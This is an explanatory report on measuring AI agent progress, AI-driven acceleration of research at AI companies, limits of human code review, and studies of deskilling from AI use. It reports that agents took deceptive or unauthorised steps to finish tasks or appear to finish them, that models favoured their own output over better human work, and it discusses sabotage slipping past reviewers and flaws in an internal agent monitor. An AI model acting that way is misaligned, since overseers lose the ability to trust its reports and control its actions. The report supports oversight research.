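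METR's time horizons also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. A model without a scaffold can write a program but can't run it, read the error message and try again. With a scaffold it can do all three, so it finishes longer tasks. METR's staff choose from scaffolds that range from simple loops to commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, and each horizon measures the model and its scaffold together. A better scaffold can therefore raise the measured horizon of a model that has not changed, and an old measurement can understate what a model can do with newer tools.

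The next gain of this kind may come from teams of agents. Cotra describes developers experimenting with manager agents that divide a project among workers and keep the records. She points out that agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation than any human team would. An overseer could use the same kind of team to inspect work, which would raise *h* as well as *a*, but METR's horizon captures only the rise in *a*.

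### Whether the curve is really exponential, and whether it will bend

METR's logistic fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible rising curve, the same for every model, and fitted its shape to the data. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new fit also predicted results on held-out task families more accurately than the standard one, by all twelve of the scores they used.

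This criticism affects the middle of METR's chart more than its conclusion. The models whose horizons changed most had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new fits nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Agents' abilities have therefore followed a similar trend to the one on METR's chart when measured on a scale where, as in chess ratings, equal steps multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. Whether that holds for longer tasks is unknown, since the data stop at about 30 hours and the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again after that.

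Small samples can also distort the fit. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from hacking contests, and those few failures lowered the whole fitted curve.

Errors in the human times may matter less for the trend than for the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The horizons could be 2.3 times longer or shorter, depending on how far the times are systematically off. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't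 change the growth rate. One bias that could change it remains untested. If METR's best people took the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks are too short, and real growth has been faster than measured.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark made up of machine-learning problems, finds a similar doubling time, 4.8 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, which is another reason to trust the growth rates more than the absolute levels. A time horizon means little when human completion time predicts AI success poorly. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this was the case for video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

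Many people expect the growth to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. A limit on reinforcement learning spending could plausibly cause the slowdown. The acceleration since 2024 coincided with a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which began as a small part of the cost of training. Companies could multiply that spending many times over while it was small, but once it takes up much of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

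METR has replied that it sees no sign of a slowdown, and that an S-curve fitted to its early part gives almost arbitrary ceilings. The mathematics bears out the second point. In a logistic curve with ceiling *L*, the growth rate at horizon *y* is

k(1 − y/L)

where *k* is the rate at the very start. Suppose agents are at 40 hours and the true ceiling is 4,000. Growth is then 1% slower than at the start, which no one could detect. With a ceiling of only 400 hours it is 10% slower, so the doubling time would be 4 months instead of 3.6. For a single model the confidence interval spans a factor of twelve, so even that difference would be hard to see. METR's data therefore cannot rule out a ceiling that agents would reach within a year or two. They only show that it has not slowed progress much so far.

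The measured acceleration is open to doubt for a similar reason. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (April 2026) argued that agents were so close to the top of the suite that the acceleration could be either real or a statistical artefact. The November update's longer tasks make an artefact less likely, but one is still possible because of the estimated human times.

Even if the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out, task length would probably go back to doubling about every seven months. The logarithmic gap would then keep widening, at half its current speed.

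The curve could also bend upwards. Cotra notes that few jobs are single year-long tasks in the way that fixing a stubborn bug is a single hour-long task. Most big software projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If agents can handle each piece and also divide up the work, then an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and its horizon would rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take a person two months. Still, the possibility is a reason to be careful about treating horizon length as a measure of ability. Gregory Lewis argues more generally, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size.

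### Work that no program can score

METR originally used only tasks that a program could score. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, because each success can trigger a reward automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a newer version of WeirdML, in which models work without external tools, but a change would be hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

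METR has seen the same division. Its *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 says that agents complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do much worse when the work needs strategic judgment. In earlier tests, agents' results dropped substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic score. The agents also routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps on hard tasks to finish them or to appear to have finished them.

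The November update therefore included tasks without a scoring program. In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal agrees that none was good enough to use, but quotes METR as rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can pass METR's bar for quality and still not be worth running. On that reading, the models are improving at this task too, but after a year the best is still only borderline. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There were too few such tasks to estimate a reliable rate of improvement.

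AI companies' records of their own work show a much larger shortfall. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), compares these records with METR's trend. On tasks that staff assigned, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives the same models horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

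The ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. If one assigned task in five is impossible or hopelessly vague, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Naam discusses both objections. Still, an error of that kind alone is unlikely to explain a factor of thirty, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

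Results on paid freelance work suggest the opposite. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

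If each project is treated as a game against the professional, with a tie counting as a win for the agent, the Elo formula puts the best agent about 640 points behind in October 2025 and about 60 behind thirteen months later. Professionals still did better on most projects, but the agents gained about 575 points in that time, while chess engines increased their lead over people by roughly 40 points a year. The two scales are not strictly comparable, and counting ties as wins overstates how well the agents did. Even so, agents are evidently improving quickly at some work that no program can score.

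Naam's conversion used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general progress. It combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty, much as METR's fit does, but without tying the result to human time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The index shows how fast *a* is rising but doesn't measure *h*, so it cannot measure the gap between them.

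In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two had tied on the index. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

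The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. An overseer who relies on such a model, such as a manager asking it to choose between a human draft and an AI one, would get advice biased towards the AI draft. No scoring program exists for this kind of task to correct the bias.

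## AI companies: faster research and the limits of human review

AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. A better model makes its developers faster, so its successor may arrive sooner, but the people who check the work have no more time than before. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request and a person supervised, corrected and approved the result.

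### How research could feed on itself

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure the strength of this loop with a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a company gets out of the same hardware. If AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run.

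Each doubling of the research total then takes

2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. At *r* = 1.2 the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months, so progress keeps speeding up even if nobody buys another chip. At *r* = 0.8 they take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers multiply. Progress feeds on itself only when *r* is above 1. The gap between AI and its overseers would then compound too, unless the overseers gained as much from each advance as the AI did.

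This calculation leaves out experiments, which need computing power regardless of the number of researchers. Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast. The loop then accelerates only if 0.55*r* exceeds 1, which requires *r* to be above about 1.8. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 27% longer than the last.

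Another correction works in the other direction, because a more efficient model may be a better researcher as well as cheaper to run. One doubling of efficiency would then be worth *k* doublings of labour. The condition for the loop to sustain itself becomes *k* × 0.55 × *r* > 1, which is met at *r* = 1.2 if *k* is above about 1.5.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revisited the same links in light of METR's findings at Anthropic. He now thinks better models add much more research labour than he had assumed, which in these terms means a higher *k*. He also slightly raised his estimate of what a given research effort yields, because reinforcement learning had made some progress easier than expected. He changed his mind only a little about compute. A near doubling of speed without a hard stop rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a compute shortage could still slow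 progress later, and some algorithms may work only at scales that need more training compute. He considers a runaway loop more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

More compute can also keep progress accelerating when the loop is too weak to do so alone. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

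The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

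Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), compared how steeply scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

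That interval covers only the error in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4, and including unreleased models raises it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then continued at the old pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

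METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

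Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed material to avoid helping other developers go faster. As a result, the public evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the public evidence that AI caused the speedup. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

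Another possible explanation, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. Epoch AI also attributes the acceleration in its measures to reasoning models.

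One doubling of the slope fits both explanations, but more data could separate them. A new training method would raise the slope once, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep raising it. The full loop cannot have started yet, since METR found that AI does not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers did describe "signs of life".

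### From twice as fast to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had described very fast AI progress in a scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The number follows if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

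Taking 80% of the added speed instead gives 1.8. METR's uncertainty affects the result far more than this choice does. With the same 80% share, an overall pace of 1.3 times the old one gives an AI-driven pace of 1.2, and an overall pace of 3 times the old one gives 2.4.

A pace of 1.7 puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that pace by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, defined as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. When they keep only the runs of their model that reach 1.7 by November 2026, the median date is February 2027. Extending the recent trend in a straight line, with no further acceleration, still gives a date before the end of 2027. The forecast therefore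 depends less on compounding than on whether METR's estimate is right, and METR's assessment was the largest influence on it.

Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger increase in how fast people work. Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute also drives capabilities, and its growth has not sped up, so software improvements must come two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that speedup, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that labour must rise perhaps tenfold. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated those polls, with good reason, as very loose evidence.

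### How much faster people really work

In early 2025, METR randomly assigned open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, as Kwa recounts.

Newer models speed developers up, but since its 2026 follow-up METR no longer trusts the design of the trial. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks where they expected AI to help a lot, so the data understate the gain. Many also run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to define. In a later METR survey (2026), respondents reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Because randomised trials now have these problems, most estimates rely on self-reports like these, and the first trial showed that developers can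 be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Kwa tried to avoid self-report by starting from Anthropic's code. By the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much of it per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model makes total output rise by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

If researchers divide their time sensibly, the answer hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for thinking, planning and other work. The data do not fit the extreme case, in which judgment is a strict bottleneck. In that case, a researcher who spent half their time coding could at most double their output, however fast coding became, and would have no use for more than twice as much code.

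Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing, and people may ask it for tools they would never have bothered to write. Kwa's estimate falls to about twofold after a rough correction for longer code, but he still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central figure and that the true gain is probably above 2.

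By Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. That is close to the AI Futures Project's 1.7, but faster research is only part of what improves a model. By Cotra's reasoning, the same gain in labour would make overall progress perhaps 1.4 times as fast, even before easy ideas run out. Better models since the spring and AI's help with work other than coding, which Kwa left out, could explain some of the gap between 1.4 and 1.7. The rest is a reason to suspect that METR's guess about AI's share is somewhat high.

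### Fixed review hours, doubling output

*Comprehension Audits* quotes Anthropic's warning that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". That bottleneck would be safe in one respect, because code would wait until someone had reviewed it. But companies can also use the code without reviewing it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

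*Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes how automation changes the oversight gap by affecting both how much oversight is needed and how much is available. More is needed because automation produces more code, experiments and decisions per week, and because each decision matters more when models improve quickly. Less may be available if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. But AI also frees time that people could spend on checking, leaves fuller records than human colleagues do, and can be monitored continuously. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes. The net effect depends partly on whether researchers use the freed time for checking or for building the next model.

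In this invented example, a team can review 1,000 changes a week, one change in 100 contains a serious fault, and reviewers catch 80% of the faults in what they read. AI doubles the number of changes every year. In the last column, an AI model first screens every change. It flags 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. People read the flagged changes first and spend any remaining time on the others.

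| Year | Changes per week | Share people can read | Faults missed per week, people alone | Faults missed per week, with AI screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 25% | 32 | 11 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.5% | 72 | 22 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 6% | 152 | 93 |

Without screening, the reviewers catch eight faults a week in every year and miss the rest. Reading a random sample doesn't raise that number, but it lets them estimate how common faults are, and a sample of 1,000 changes gives as good an estimate in year 4 as in year 1. A company could use the estimate to decide when to stop, but a single act of sabotage in year 3 would have a seven-in-eight chance of falling outside the sample.

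AI screening keeps the share of missed faults below 30% for three years. Then the flagged changes alone exceed what people can read, and the number of missed faults quadruples in a year. Preventing that would require the rate of false alarms to halve every time output doubles. Alternatively, if the AI that writes the code halved its fault rate each year, the number of faults would stay at ten a week.

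The screen's 90% is also the number the team knows least about, since the screening model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. The team can test for this by reading some of the changes the screen cleared. In year 3, though, only about one cleared change in 900 contains a fault, so 100 spot checks a week would find one roughly every eleven weeks. By then the company may have replaced both models.

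*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a more direct test called oversight red-teaming, which means ordering an AI system to sabotage the research and seeing whether the overseers notice. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

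Real output has grown faster than in the table. Kwa reports that code per contributor at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times two quarters later, doubling every three to four months. At that rate, the table's four years of growth would take about fourteen months. *Comprehension Audits* also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found more code and fewer human review comments per line, with far fewer on code from automated accounts. Better code could explain part of the drop in comments, but probably not all of it.

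### Making researchers explain what they built

*Comprehension Audits*, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in October 2026, proposes checking people's understanding instead of every line. The process has six stages:

1. Independent auditors with a specialist's qualifications learn the company's systems and methods.
2. They follow the research as it happens, including experiments, code changes and approvals for large training runs.
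3. They choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because of warning signs. A contribution can be one experiment or the work of hundreds of agents, and whoever directed it and accepted the results is answerable for it.
4. They question the people responsible, as in a thesis defence, for perhaps ninety minutes and at short notice so that nobody can cram. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. For every important aspect of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, at least one of them must have a thorough understanding. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.
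5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, which the contributors can appeal. After a fail, the company halts every release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the contributors can show that they understand it. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything.
6. The auditors look for patterns across audits and recommend changes.

If a fraction *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, they find at least one failure with probability

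1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. The method is therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a rare lapse. Even a team that understands its work well can also miss a fault that an AI system has hidden in it.

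The scheme's main attraction is that it halts work after a failed audit, whereas in the table output grows whether or not anyone keeps up. If people stopped understanding the work, they would start failing audits, and the company would have to stop building on it. AI work would then advance no faster than people could follow, at least in the areas the audits test, so the gap in understanding would tend to stabilize. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes an AI company's progress conditional on whether people still understand the work.

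### Slowing the AI side

A developer can also delay its own systems. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release, and that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

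A pause of eleven days delays the widening of the gap by about eleven days. It gives reviewers little time to catch up, since in year 3 of the example they would need seven weeks to read what they had skipped in one week. Lasting requirements can do more because they affect every model. Companies use new models internally first, so slowing public releases alone does not slow the research loop, and it might leave outsiders further behind what the company already has. The review before staff use is more relevant because it delays when a model can help build its successor. *Comprehension Audits* mentions a proposal by Lifland and others for a mandatory delay of this kind. Each round of the loop would then take at least as long as the delay, however high *r* was.

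Rules that depend on the speed of research are hard to apply because nobody can measure that speed well. Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public report in August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Estimates of the speedup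 range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company could defend a claim that it was above or below a factor of two.

Competition also makes it harder to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. But Tom's Hardware reports that the company would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since stopping alone would only change who leads. To verify this, outsiders would need to see how a company uses its models and computing power. METR had more access to Anthropic than it expected, but it neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through.

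## What working with AI does to people's own skills

A capability gap can also widen because the overseer gets worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation could cause this, with examples mostly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, but after a long time only watching, the same person may overshoot and make it oscillate. The machine also tends to fail when something unusual is happening, so an operator who is out of practice has to take over when the work requires more skill than usual.

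Even highly motivated people also can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person who has to judge those decisions "has been given an impossible task".

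If better AI means people practice less, the share *s* from the first section is negative. But a single drop in skill when AI arrives would widen the gap only once. The gap compounds only if each improvement in AI reduces people's skill by more than the one before.

Bainbridge also worried about later operators of automated plants. Operators in her time had once run the plants by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Classroom teaching could not replace that experience, because the knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Losing a skill is a different problem from never acquiring it, and researchers have studied the two problems in different people.

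### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

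The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. A bigger concern is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would happen if their earlier rates had been high partly by chance.

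Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A pooled analysis of twenty randomized trials had put the benefit of such systems at about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had lost so much ability that the AI could not make up for it, or something else, such as the patients or the workload, had changed. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that the earlier trials overstated the benefit because the participating doctors' unaided performance had already dropped.

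Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. The researchers suspect the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. This might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, though patients would be no better off in the meantime.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline at one Japanese centre between 2021 and 2023, when half of its examination rooms had AI. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies and matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas maintained a higher detection rate, and the others showed no significant change. In both countries, about half of the examinations were still done without AI, so neither study shows what happens to doctors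 who always have it.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Doctors without AI had found more of the larger and more advanced growths, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The centre did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers to begin with. If the letter is right, though, a tool can raise an overseer's score while making them worse at catching the errors that matter most.

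### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial from Anthropic, tested whether AI keeps people from learning a new skill. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

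The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, PPC Land reports. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned by fixing them. Debugging is the skill an overseer needs most when AI-written code goes wrong.

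Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
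| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the differences in scores may partly reflect differences between the people. Still, the groups in the first and fourth rows both let the AI write their code, and the group that then asked questions about the code scored more than twice as high as the other.

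The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial can't show how long the difference lasts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes another experiment with 120 participants and a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because users of agents don't have to think about what to ask.

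### Tutors that help and tutors that don't

Other trials found that students learned more with AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes used a tutoring mode of Gemini in half of their lessons. Their test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong gained more.

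The teachers played a large part in this. They set the goals of each lesson, had students work with Gemini in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. The trial compared this whole arrangement with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show how much Gemini itself contributed.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. But Fan describes a 117-person experiment in which help from ChatGPT raised essay scores while making no detectable difference to how much the writers learned.

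*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). In its own experiment, students who had used AI scored higher on a later test without it, and about half the gain remained after a week. These students did not rate their own knowledge higher, so people may overestimate or underestimate AI's effect on their skills.

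### What separates learning from dependence

The obvious explanation for these mixed results is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. The trial that comes closest to testing this, by Bastani and colleagues, gave about a thousand high-school students one of two AI mathematics tutors built on the same model, or no tutor. Fan reports that, compared with students who had no tutor, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam as those with no tutor. The hints avoided most or all of the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to detectably better exam results.

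Feedback seems to help more when it follows an attempt. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and most of the measured skills improved by about one standard deviation. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI chose the practice problems but students solved them themselves, and their exam scores rose by 0.15. Leaving more of the work to students doesn't always help, though. In another trial, students who received only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them, and direct advice roughly tripled the odds that students revised their work.

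In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then removed the AI without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people given AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Most of those given AI (61%) said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the remaining problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, although the two groups had started out about equally skilled.

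Forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had practised more, and those who had asked AI for answers may have got used to not trying. Those who had asked for answers skipped more problems than people who had worked without AI, but the increase was not statistically significant across everyone who had used AI.

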